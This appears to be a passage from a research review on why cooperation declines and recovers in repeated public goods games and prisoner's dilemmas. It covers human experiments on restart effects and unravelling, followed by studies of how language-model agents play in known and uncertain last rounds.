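Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, tested whether people return to giving because they want to help. He first reproduced the restart effect. It disappeared when he hid contributions so that players could no longer influence their groupmates, but it still occurred when players knew that their groupmates were computers programmed to reproduce human decisions.

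Someone who only wants to help others should give whether or not anyone can see it, and has no reason to give to a computer. Both results are evidence against that explanation. Burton-Chellew concludes that the restart effect comes from self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the game's payoffs. On this view, players give to influence others, and some are confused and do this even with computers.

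The confused players seem to have misjudged how their giving would affect what they got back. If they had thought that a contributed token always earned more than a kept one, they would have given just as readily when their contributions were invisible. The explanation must also account for the timing, since the same players had been giving less before the restart. Perhaps they thought the new series might turn out differently.

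The invisible treatment is stronger evidence against unconditional generosity than against conditional cooperation. People who want to match their groupmates might also have given little because they expected the others to give little once nobody could set an example.

Other researchers disagree about how much confusion matters in these games. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher argued in 2023 that confusion cannot explain contribution patterns. In an earlier experiment, which Andreoni and Croson describe, Andreoni paid some players according to how their earnings ranked against others'. Cooperating can only lower a player's rank, so he treated any contributions in that condition as confusion. By this measure, confusion accounted for at least a third of cooperation in the ordinary game, and a taste for cooperation accounted for at least 43 per cent. He did not study restarts in that experiment,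 but the result suggests that people may have different reasons for giving again after one.

This table compares the simplest version of each explanation with what happened.

| Why players might give after a restart | Same group | New group every round | Contributions invisible | Computer groupmates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To encourage later giving | Rise | No rise | No rise | Rise only if players think computers respond |
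| They expect others to give again | Rise | Rise if they expect it of strangers | Rise if hope returns anyway | Rise if they expect it of computers |
| They want to help others again | Rise | Rise | Rise | No rise |
| They again think that giving always pays | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Observed | Large rise | Small rise or none | No rise | Rise |

The investment explanation fits the first three columns well, and it fits the last if some players treated the computers as though they would respond. Renewed expectations can also fit all four columns, but only with extra assumptions about what people expect in each case.

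### Recognising a restart effect

In the restart effect, cooperation falls over a series of rounds, then rises when the experimenter unexpectedly announces a new series, even though the players remember the old one. The rise should come in the first round after the announcement, before anyone has seen a groupmate give again. In the clearest version, the rules, payoffs and groups stay the same.

This pattern shows that the players had not lost the ability to cooperate. Andreoni's partners gave very little in round ten, yet minutes later, without further training or practice, they gave almost as much as they had at the start. If they had permanently forgotten the rules or become unable to see the benefits of cooperation, announcing more rounds should not have helped. Players who forgot the earlier rounds would be playing a first game again, and we could learn little about the earlier decline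 from their high giving. A language-model agent must therefore keep the old record in its prompt, because otherwise the restart also removes the defections it might be reacting to.

But the restart announcement could reverse a temporary lapse, because it interrupts play, gives people a moment to think and may remind them what the game is about. The borrowers in Sierra Leone had not forgotten how joint loans worked, but on Sabin and colleagues' account their effort had deteriorated, and a new loan restored it for a while. So a recovery after a restart is stronger evidence against a lasting loss of ability than against tiredness or lapsed attention.

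The recovery also does not prove that players were being strategic. They may have given again because they hoped that others would, because they wanted to re-establish a norm, or because they misunderstood how their giving would affect their earnings. Changing the length of the new series would help separate these motives. A player who gives only to encourage later giving should give nothing if the experimenter announces exactly one extra round, but has a reason to start again if the experimenter announces ten. A player who responds mainly to the feeling of a new beginning might give in both cases.

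## What do people learn over rounds and repeated games?

Contributions recover after a restart and then fall again, so the decline still needs an explanation. Part of the decline comes from what players learn through experience. During a single game, they learn how generous their groupmates are. Players who go on to play many games with different partners also learn how such games usually go, including when partners tend to start defecting.

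### Giving a little less than the others

Fischbacher and Gächter asked whether contributions fall because people grow pessimistic about their groupmates or because they prefer to give less than their groupmates do. They measured expectations and preferences separately in the same people. In one part of the experiment, played once for money, each person filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. One randomly chosen member of each group then contributed according to their table, while the other three contributed amounts they had already chosen, so everyone had a reason to fill in the table truthfully. In the other part, the ten-round game, players also guessed their groupmates' average contribution and earned a small bonus for close guesses.

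In the tables, 55 per cent of people gave more when the others gave more, and 23 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 per cent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10 per cent fitted none of these types. People filled in the tables before the ten rounds in half the sessions and afterwards in the other half, and the two sets of tables looked alike. After ten rounds of falling contributions, people were apparently still as willing to give to a generous group, but they no longer expected their group to be generous.

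On average, expectations followed the rule

$$b_t = 0.569\,b_{t-1} + 0.415\,c_{t-1} + 0.118,$$

where $b_t$ is what a player expects the others to give in round *t*, and $c_{t-1}$ is what the others gave in the round before. The two weights add up to almost 1. If everyone gave exactly what they expected from the others, contributions would therefore stay near their starting level of about 8 tokens, as they did when Fischbacher and Gächter simulated such players. When they used people's actual preferences instead, the simulated contributions fell and followed the real averages closely. So the decline starts with people giving less than they expect from others, and expectations fall because contributions have fallen.

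In a made-up example, every player gives 80 per cent of the previous round's average, starting from 10 tokens. In the second row of the table, players still give 80 per cent of what they expect, but they start by expecting 12.5 tokens and adjust gradually, putting a weight of 0.42 on the last round and 0.58 on their previous expectation.

| Round (invented data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
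|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a repeat of the last round | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Adjust expectations gradually | 10 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

None of these players has thought about the end of the game, so their first ten rounds would look the same if the game lasted a hundred rounds. The curve differs from that of an end-game effect because the largest drops come first. In Anderson and colleagues' eleven-round game, by contrast, contributions fell fastest over the last four rounds.

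The decline doesn't require any free riders, either. Fischbacher and Gächter also simulated groups in which everyone had the same average preferences. Contributions in these groups fell at nearly the same rate as real contributions until the last few rounds, when they levelled off while real contributions kept falling. Differences between people seem to matter mostly in those last rounds.

People contributed more than their tables predicted, especially in the first five rounds, perhaps because some hoped to raise everyone's expectations. The loss of this extra generosity could have added to the decline. But none of this requires people to learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens, which is the kind of learning that Andreoni's restart is evidence against.

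### Learning to cooperate, then to defect first

To study learning over repeated games, Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, changing partners after every game. In each round, two cooperators earned 60 pfennigs each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50.

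Selten and Stoecker looked for games in which both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, once either had defected, both defected until the end. This pattern appeared in 18 per cent of the first five games and 96 per cent of the last five. The students first learned to cooperate, and only later discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. That order is hard to reconcile with the reputation account, which predicts that players will cooperate and then defect near the end even in their first game.

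From game 13 to game 25, the average round in which students planned to defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4. The students played in six separate groups, and the average fell in all of them, though at different speeds. By game 25, it was 5.5 in one group and still 9.0 in another.

To explain these shifts, Selten and Stoecker proposed a simple learning rule. Each student plans to defect in a certain round. If the partner defects before that round, the student may move the plan one round earlier. The student may also do this if both defect in the same round, but is less likely to. A student who defects first never finds out how long the partner would have cooperated and may have defected too early, so the student sometimes moves the plan one round later. Students moved their plans in a direction the rule excludes in only 21 of 585 cases. Because plans can move both ways, unravelling could stop partway,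 and Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear.

Selten and Stoecker's averages are partly inferred. In 198 of 621 cases the partner defected first, so the student's own plan was not observed. Selten and Stoecker took the plan from the student's written reasons in 84 of these cases and estimated it in the rest. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, also object that the average includes only games with a clear end effect, so it covers different students from game to game. That probably matters little from the thirteenth game on, since at least 16 of the 18 pairs showed a clear end effect in each of those games.

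Andreoni and Miller's 1993 experiment poses a more serious difficulty because it seemed to show the opposite. Its players also played ten-round games, and across 20 games the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 to round 5.5.

Embrey and colleagues reconciled these results by re-analysing five earlier experiments with 340 people and running a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 games. They found that people gradually settle on what they call threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of round seven cooperates for six rounds, as long as the partner does too, then defects for the rest of the game. If either player defects sooner, the player using the threshold strategy defects from then on. In the earlier experiments, these strategies could account for 52 per cent of play in the first game and 79 per cent in the last. In the new experiment, the share rose from 60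 to 85 per cent.

Beginners often defect early, return to cooperation and then defect again. Suppose a player plans to cooperate for four rounds but sometimes slips and defects in round two. As these slips disappear, the player's first defection comes later on average, although the plan hasn't changed. Players also learn to defect just before they expect their partners to, so they plan to defect earlier. Average cooperation can rise, fall or stay level, depending on which change is faster.

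Both changes appeared in the new experiment's most favourable condition, an eight-round game with a mild temptation to defect. Average cooperation rose from 48 per cent in game one to 61 per cent in game eight, then fell to 52 per cent by game 30. When Embrey and colleagues set aside games that broke down in round one, the most common round for a first defection moved earlier by about one round for every ten games. With those games included, the average first defection came in round 5.3 in both halves of the session.

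### How risky it is to cooperate first

Cooperation unravelled much faster in some of Embrey and colleagues' games than in others. To explain the differences, they used a measure of how confident players must be in their partner before cooperation is worth trying.

Rescale the payoffs so that each round of joint defection earns 0 and each round of joint cooperation earns 1. As before, *g* is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator. Let ℓ be the loss from cooperating with a defector, and let *H* be the number of rounds. A player considers only two plans, which are to cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, or to defect throughout. Suppose the partner follows the cooperative plan with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. The player's two plans earn the same when

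$$pH - (1-p)\ell = p(1+g),$$

and solving for *p* gives

$$p^* = \frac{\ell}{(H-1)+\ell-g}.$$

Economists call this number the size of the basin of attraction of "always defect". With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *g* is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so cooperating is worthwhile in a ten-round game if the player thinks the partner has at least a 1 in 17 chance of cooperating. In a four-round game, the chance must be at least 1 in 5. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable but no riskier, since a player following the cooperative plan can lose to a defector in only one round.

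The new experiment used two sets of payoffs. In both, each player earned 51 units for joint cooperation and 39 for joint defection. In the harsh version, a lone defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5. In the mild version, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22. The table gives each game's *p*\*, calculated from these payoffs, and the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Game | *p*\* | Round one, games 1–15 | Round one, games 16–30 | All rounds, games 1–15 | All rounds, games 16–30 |
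|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 15.4 | 9.0 |
| Harsh, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 34.6 | 33.2 |
| Mild, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| Mild, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 60.1 | 55.2 |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the harsh eight-round game and the mild four-round game had the same *p*\*. Cooperation in round one did not differ significantly between the two games in either half of the session. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in long games because they struggle to reason backwards through so many rounds, which would predict more round-one cooperation in the eight-round game despite its harsher payoffs. The two rates were almost identical in the first half, but in the second half the rate was 12 percentage points higher in the eight-round game, as the older view predicts, so a longer game may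 have some effect beyond its effect on *p*\*.

The measure also helps to explain how long cooperation lasts. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned and used the estimates to simulate much longer sessions. In the mild eight-round game, the simulated players still cooperated in the early rounds after 1,000 games, although cooperation was slowly declining. In the other three games, it soon fell below 10 per cent. When the simulated players from the mild eight-round game were given the harsh payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. The payoffs, rather than differences in how the students learned, accounted for most of the difference in how fast cooperation declined.

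### Four hundred games

A laboratory session is too short to show where unravelling ends. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) followed the same people online for 20 consecutive weekdays. They played 20 ten-round games a day, with anonymous partners who changed after every game. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, playing an average of 375 games each.

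Round-one cooperation was high from the start. For about a week, cooperation in rounds nine and ten fell from day to day and first defections moved earlier, which looked like unravelling. From day seven on, Mao and colleagues found no significant day-to-day change in when players first defected. Over the whole experiment, players cooperated in more than 84 per cent of their choices.

They traced this stability to 36 "resilient cooperators", almost 40 per cent of the group, who in at least 80 per cent of their games after the first week kept cooperating until their partner defected. These players did this even though they had earned less than the others every day since day two. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had behaved this way, and 33 of them were among the 36. Some gave fairness or the other person's earnings as a reason, while others thought cooperation was in their own long-term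 interest.

The experiment's payoffs show how such players can stop unravelling. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, two defectors earned 3 each, and a lone defector earned 7 while the cooperator earned 1. A player who has been defecting from round nine and switches to round eight gains 2 points if the partner starts in round eight or nine, but loses 2 if the partner starts in round ten or never defects first. Moving earlier raises the player's expected score only if partners who start in round eight or nine outnumber those who hold out longer. If 40 per cent never defect first and another 15 per cent wait until round ten, the player does better to stay at round nine.

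Mao and colleagues' simulations led to a similar result. Without resilient cooperators, the simulated players' first defections moved back to round one over 400 games. When 40 per cent were resilient, round nine became the most common threshold for defecting, and cooperation in the last three rounds remained stable for 4,000 games. The critical share for sustaining cooperation was about 10 per cent. But the resilient players in the simulation could never give up cooperating, so it shows what would happen if some people were permanently resilient without testing whether any are. Some real players did give up. One described cooperating at first, being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, and then defecting in round ten, later in round nine and finally in round eight.

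The conditions also favoured cooperation, because *p*\* is only 1/9 with these payoffs and players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again over the month. The resilient share may well be smaller in a game that favours cooperation less.

A restart effect appeared between days. From the last game of one day to the first game of the next, cooperation rose by 17 percentage points in round nine and 14 in round ten, then declined again during the day. The players kept what they had learned, since the pattern was stable from one day to the next, but a night's break undid part of the latest decline. The learning model in the simulations could not reproduce this.

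### How little a learning account needs

Selten and Stoecker's players adjust a plan, and Embrey and colleagues' simulated players hold beliefs about every strategy a partner might use. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried to predict cooperation with much simpler models of learning. They used data from 161 sessions of prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random, in which 2,612 people made 232,298 choices.

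In their model, only the choice in the first round of a game changes with experience. A player opens by cooperating with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-0.268\,+\,1.291\Delta\,+\,E)}}.$$

Δ measures how favourable the game is to cooperation. It is the continuation probability minus the minimum needed to make cooperating worthwhile when the partner is equally likely to retaliate permanently after a defection or to always defect (0.6 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0). *E* is the player's experience and starts at zero. After each game, *E* rises by 0.182 times the player's total payoff in that game if the player opened with cooperation, and falls by the same amount if the player opened with defection.

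After round one, players react only to the previous round, and those reactions never change. They cooperate 99.5 per cent of the time if both players cooperated in that round, 35.5 per cent if only one did, and 1.2 per cent if neither did.

In a game where *g* and ℓ both equal 2 and the continuation probability is 0.8, which makes Δ zero, a beginner opens with cooperation 43.3 per cent of the time. After a five-round game in which both players always cooperate, that rate rises to 65.6 per cent. If the player instead defects on a cooperator in round one and both defect in the remaining four rounds, the rate falls to 30.6 per cent.

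Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used a learning model to predict average cooperation in each session without using any of that session's choices. The model's squared error was 73 per cent lower than that of a constant guess, and it predicted about as well as the best machine-learning method they tried. Adding more types of player, or letting players also learn in later rounds, hardly improved the predictions. They estimate that by the last game of a session, learning accounts for about 88 per cent of the differences the model predicts between treatments, and the direct effect of Δ accounts for the rest.

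Even this model produces some decline within a game. If 43.3 per cent of players cooperate in round one, the fixed reactions alone lower cooperation to 36 per cent in round two and 34 per cent in round three. A pair in which only one player cooperates is more likely to move to joint defection than to joint cooperation. These reactions could explain part of the fall in cooperation that Dal Bó saw in games with a constant chance of continuing.

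The model's players don't count rounds, so it cannot produce unravelling, in which players defect earlier as they repeat a game with a known end. To do this, a player must learn something tied to a particular round, such as when partners usually defect.

### Recognising learning

An experimenter can detect learning across games by comparing the same round in successive games of equal length. Round eight has the same number of rounds before and after it in game 20 as in game two, but by game 20 the player has finished 18 more games. In unravelling, cooperation in the late rounds falls from game to game, starting with the last round and spreading backwards, while the early rounds remain cooperative. A late drop in a player's first game cannot come from unravelling, because the player has no earlier games to learn from.

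Payoffs should also affect learning. Cooperation should unravel faster when players need more confidence in their partner to make cooperating worthwhile. Early rounds stay cooperative only if the payoffs are favourable enough. In the four-round games with harsh payoffs, cooperation fell in round one as well.

Unravelling and the end-game effect can occur together, because part of what players learn is how early to defect before a known end. Imperfect matching is easier to distinguish from both because it depends on what the other players do. Suppose an experimenter replaces a player's groupmates with programs that contribute 10 tokens every round, and the player knows this. A player who gives 80 per cent of what others give should then contribute 8 tokens every round, including the last.

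## Do language models reason about how many rounds remain?

A language-model agent in round ten of a ten-round game can often tell from its prompt that the round is the last. If it defects, it may have worked out that cooperating can no longer earn it anything, or it may be defecting out of habit. Explanations of the prisoner's dilemma often include the advice to defect in the last round, and a model trained on many of them could apply that advice without checking whether it suits the game it is playing.

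An agent may defect in the last round because it computes from the horizon, using the payoffs and the number of rounds left to find the choice that earns more. Or it may follow a last-round rule, a learned habit of defecting when the prompt labels a round the last, whatever the payoffs. Both lead to defection in the last round of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so to tell them apart, an experimenter needs a game in which defecting in the last round earns less than cooperating. Changing the horizon also helps, since an agent that computes should respond to how much of the game is left even when no round is labeled the last.

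### Cooperation in a known last round

Affonso analysed 7,668 ten-round sequences whose prompts numbered each round, as in "round 1 of 10". This table shows the average cooperation rates, in per cent, of seven of the models across prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and similar dilemmas.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
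| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In the 61 cooperation games Affonso lists for Gemini 3 Pro, the model cooperated in about 33 in round nine and in none in round ten. Retaliation can't explain this drop. One opponent was a program that always cooperates, and several others cooperate as long as the model does, so many opponents must still have been cooperating in round nine. Cooperation by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 fell just as suddenly, from lower levels. For all three models, the arrival of the last round is the only plausible cause.

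The drop also distorts a common measure of how a model treats its partner. Affonso reports that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated, but this average includes round ten, when the rate was zero. If opponents cooperated about as often in round nine as in the other rounds, the model's rate in rounds two to nine was closer to 87 per cent. Some of its apparent failure to reciprocate is therefore an end-game effect.

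Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation didn't fall between rounds eight and nine. Full backward induction would have led it to defect in round nine and every earlier round too, so it took at most the first step of that reasoning, which is to defect in the last round. Stopping there may have been right, because the frontier models played only against fixed programs, and the best reply to a program that reciprocates until the last round is to defect only in that round.

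The model wasn't told that it faced a program, but it could have inferred from the record that its partner reciprocated. Affonso compares the model's play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, but a rule for the last round would produce the same zeros.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows no end-game effect in this table. It cooperated slightly more in round ten than in round nine. Its cooperation had fallen a long way from 100 per cent by then, but about two thirds of the fall happened between rounds one and two, with eight rounds still to play.

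The choice of opponents probably explains that early fall. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the thirteen programs open with a defection and another chooses at random, so about 27 per cent of opponents should defect in round one. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent's cooperation and 4.5 per cent after a defection. Together, these figures predict a cooperation rate in round two of

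$$0.73 \times 92.8 + 0.27 \times 4.5 \approx 69 \text{ per cent},$$

and the observed rate was 70.8 per cent. The match is only approximate, since the observed rate also includes games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

The same two response rates would produce the model's 56.9 per cent in round ten if 41 per cent of opponents had defected in round nine. The round-by-round choices in Affonso's public dataset could confirm whether they did. A rise from 27 to 41 per cent is plausible because Opus 4.6 occasionally defected on a cooperating opponent, and a program such as grim trigger responds to one defection by defecting for the rest of the game. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Anthropic models cooperated in every round, including the last, against the program that always cooperates. Each model played only one such game, but the results suggest that their cooperation need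 not decline when their partner's doesn't.

Opus 4.6's average cooperation in late rounds is weak evidence about how it reasons about the number of rounds left. It had the same round counter in its prompt as Gemini 3 Pro, and its choices didn't change when the counter reached ten. Affonso acknowledges that such models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The response to a last round can also change between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated equally often in both.

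### When skipping the last payment is a mistake

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which defecting in the last round can be very expensive. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. The group reaches the target exactly if everyone pays 2 units per round.

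Suppose that everyone has done this for nine rounds. The pool stands at 108 and each player has 22 units left. A player who expects the other five to pay 2 units again can also pay and keep 20 units for certain. If the player skips the payment, the pool stops at 118, and the player keeps 22 units with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. Paying is better on average when

$$20 > 22(1-p),$$

which means whenever *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The lowest positive risk in the experiment was 10 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, skipping leaves the player with an average of 2.2 units instead of 20.

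If the pool already holds 110 units or more after round nine, five payments of 2 are enough to reach the target, so a player can safely skip. An agent that calculates what the group still needs should therefore pay only if its payment is necessary, while an agent with a last-round rule should skip in either case.

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies, choosing the kind that a business might use to run many agents. The next table shows how often (in per cent) each model paid nothing in games with the basic prompt.

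| Model | Round 10, its payment is needed | Round 10, the others' payments are enough | Round 10, target already reached | Rounds 7–9, target already reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 93 | 80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 9 | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 13 | 92 | 90 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Qwen3-235B skipped its last payment 93 per cent of the time, whether or not the group needed it. When six copies played together, they reached the target in 2 per cent of games, although every group would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous move. The expected payoff was 10.9 units per player, compared with an average of 25.5 for an ideal group over the same set of risks.

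Skipping the last payment would have been sensible if Qwen3-235B expected the others to skip too, because its own 2 units couldn't then have got the group to the target. In games among copies of itself, this expectation would usually have been right. The choice is harder to defend in games with five programs that had paid 2 units in every round. The model still skipped, and the group missed the target in almost every game because of that one missing payment. But nobody had told the model that its partners were programs, so it could have expected them to stop paying in the last round.

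The final column of the table shows that this defence can't fully explain the model's play. Once the pool has reached 120, another payment helps nobody, whatever the other players do. In rounds seven to nine, Qwen3-235B kept paying into a full pool 99 per cent of the time. In round ten it stopped in 80 per cent of cases. An agent working out whether its payment could make a difference would have stopped earlier. The prompt didn't show the running total, so the model might have failed to add up the contributions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the same information and usually stopped in time.

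Huynh and colleagues also tested how well simple rules predict each model's choices over whole games. "Pay 2 until round ten, then pay nothing" predicted 94 per cent of Qwen3-235B's choices, better than any other named rule. "Always pay 2" predicted 86 per cent. A statistical model that could also use the state of the pool, the other players' contributions and the level of risk predicted 96 per cent, and it was no less accurate without the level of risk.

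This is the best available example of a last-round rule, though the rule seems to depend on the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues changed the wording, Qwen3-235B's rate of dropping out in the last round varied widely. When they deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, the model's average total payment at the lowest and highest risks rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its groups began to reach the target. We also can't tell from the model's choices where the habit came from. It may have learned from other games to defect in the last round, but nobody has traced the behaviour to its training.

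A single agent with this rule can make a group fail when it would otherwise succeed. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six agents with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games. The other five agents had usually contributed exactly their share, so there were no spare units to cover a missing contribution. Across all kinds of mixed groups that included Qwen3-235B, 323 games failed. If every Qwen3-235B agent that contributed nothing in the last round had contributed 2 units, and all other choices had stayed the same, the group would have reached the target in 92 per cent of those games.

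GPT-5.6 Luna's choices look much more like computation. It almost always paid when the group needed its payment, skipped about half the time when the others' payments would be enough, and always stopped paying in rounds seven to ten once the pool was full. It didn't stop paying just because it was the last round.

This kind of calculation can still cause a late drop. With 110 units in the pool after round nine, the group can do without one of its six payments, but each player can see that the other five payments would be enough. If each player skips with a probability of 0.53, independently of the others, the chance that at least five pay is

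$$0.47^6 + 6 \times 0.53 \times 0.47^5 \approx 0.08.$$

In games among copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, groups that were ahead of schedule after round nine reached the target 27 per cent of the time. Groups exactly on schedule reached it 92 per cent of the time, because no player could rely on the others to make up for a low contribution. The groups that missed the target would show a last-round fall in contributions much like Qwen3-235B's, even though GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the amount in the pool and Qwen3-235B responded to the round number.

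GPT-5.6 Luna calculated less well over the whole game. When the risk is below one half, a group earns more on average if nobody pays anything. With the basic prompt, the model paid about 20 units in total at every positive risk level. It paid much less at a 10 per cent risk (7.7 units) than at a 90 per cent risk (20.1 units) only when the prompt stated that nothing mattered except its own final payoff. Strong caution about losing everything could justify paying at low risk, and may explain the payments under the basic prompt. Alternatively, the model may have calculated only near the end, when few choices were left.

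### The same game without a fixed end

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied the horizon and also tested what happens when the prompt announces the last round. He used Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models played a public goods game in groups of four, with the same 20 tokens and return of 0.4 per contributed token as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment. One version of the prompt described a ten-round game, and another described a game with no fixed end, in which each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

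The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, across several settings of the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The smaller models didn't respond to whether the game had a fixed end, and neither did models of any size without instruction tuning.

A game with an 80 per cent chance of continuing lasts five rounds on average, only half as long as the fixed game. If the model had given more because it expected more rounds, it should have given less here. Game theory does offer a reason to give more. With these payoffs, full cooperation earns each player 32 tokens a round, while keeping everything earns 44 once and then 20 in every later round if the others stop contributing for good. With a continuation probability of δ, cooperating is at least as good when

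$$\frac{32}{1-\delta} \ge 44 + \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

or when δ is at least 1/2. An 80 per cent chance of continuing is well above this threshold, while backward induction rules out cooperation in the ten-round game.

The model might have worked this out, or it might have associated indefinite games with cooperation. Teo favours the second explanation because the model showed no sign of calculation near the end of the fixed game. When he added "This is the final round" to the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave its usual amount at every temperature except one. He treats the exception as noise because it didn't replicate. An agent that had worked backwards from the last round of a ten-round game should at least defect when that round arrives. The model also had no rule for defecting in the last round, because the announcement would have triggered it.

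This comparison is useful because the prompts for ordinary rounds of Teo's fixed game don't include the current round number. The model has to infer it from the record of past rounds, which a small model might fail to do. Announcing the last round removes that difficulty. But Teo's example prompt for this test lists only two past rounds of a ten-round game before announcing the last one. If the test used such short records, the model received conflicting information about which round it was in, and the missing drop would be weaker evidence.

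Anderson and colleagues' students also gave more under a random ending than under a known one, by an average of 0.65 of their five tokens, or 13 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter model's difference was between 9 and 17 per cent. These differences are similar, but the students' contributions collapsed in the late rounds of the games with a known ending. Across Teo's main experiment, contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, while those of the human players he used for comparison fell by 0.91. An experimenter who compared only the average contributions under the two endings could conclude that the model reproduced the human end-game effect when it had none.

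Teo tested only one continuation probability, so his results can't show whether the model would have responded to a different one. If the model only recognises a type of game, it should give about the same amount whether the chance of continuing is 30 or 80 per cent. An agent that applied the inequality above would stop cooperating at some point as the chance fell from 80 to 30 per cent.

### A higher chance of ending

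In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros varied the probability that the game would end after each round. They put language models and ten fixed programs into tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, they gave the model this probability and told it to maximise its total score. The table shows the percentage of choices in which each of the two more advanced models cooperated.

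| Chance of ending after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a game, in rounds | about 10 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6 | 87.1 | 95.7 |

The chance of another round is 90 per cent in the first condition, 75 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. The threshold calculated earlier for these payoffs is 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cooperated above the threshold and almost always defected below it, as an agent should if it reasons about how many rounds are likely to remain.

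Gemini's cooperation must have collapsed to 2.2 per cent in response to the stated chance of the game ending, because it rarely cooperated even in the first round. When a game lasts one and a third rounds on average, about three quarters of all choices are first-round choices. Even if all of Gemini's cooperative choices came in first rounds, it cooperated in only about 3 per cent of first rounds. In a first round, the model has no record of its partner's behaviour, so it can't be retaliating, and the prompt is at its shortest, so the model has had no time to lose track of the task. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but a difference of more than 70 percentage points from the other conditions is too large for that to matter much.

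The smaller difference between the 10 and 25 per cent conditions is much weaker evidence. The tournaments had five phases, and programs that scored badly disappeared between them. In the tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, the program that alternates between cooperation and defection was gone by the third phase, and the random program was gone by the fifth. With a 25 per cent chance, both survived to the end. Gemini may have cooperated less in that tournament because it met more opponents that defected for no reason. In another tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, most of its opponents were other language models, and its cooperation rate rose to 92.5 per cent. Changing the opponents had almost as large an effect as raising the chance of ending from 10 to 25 per cent.

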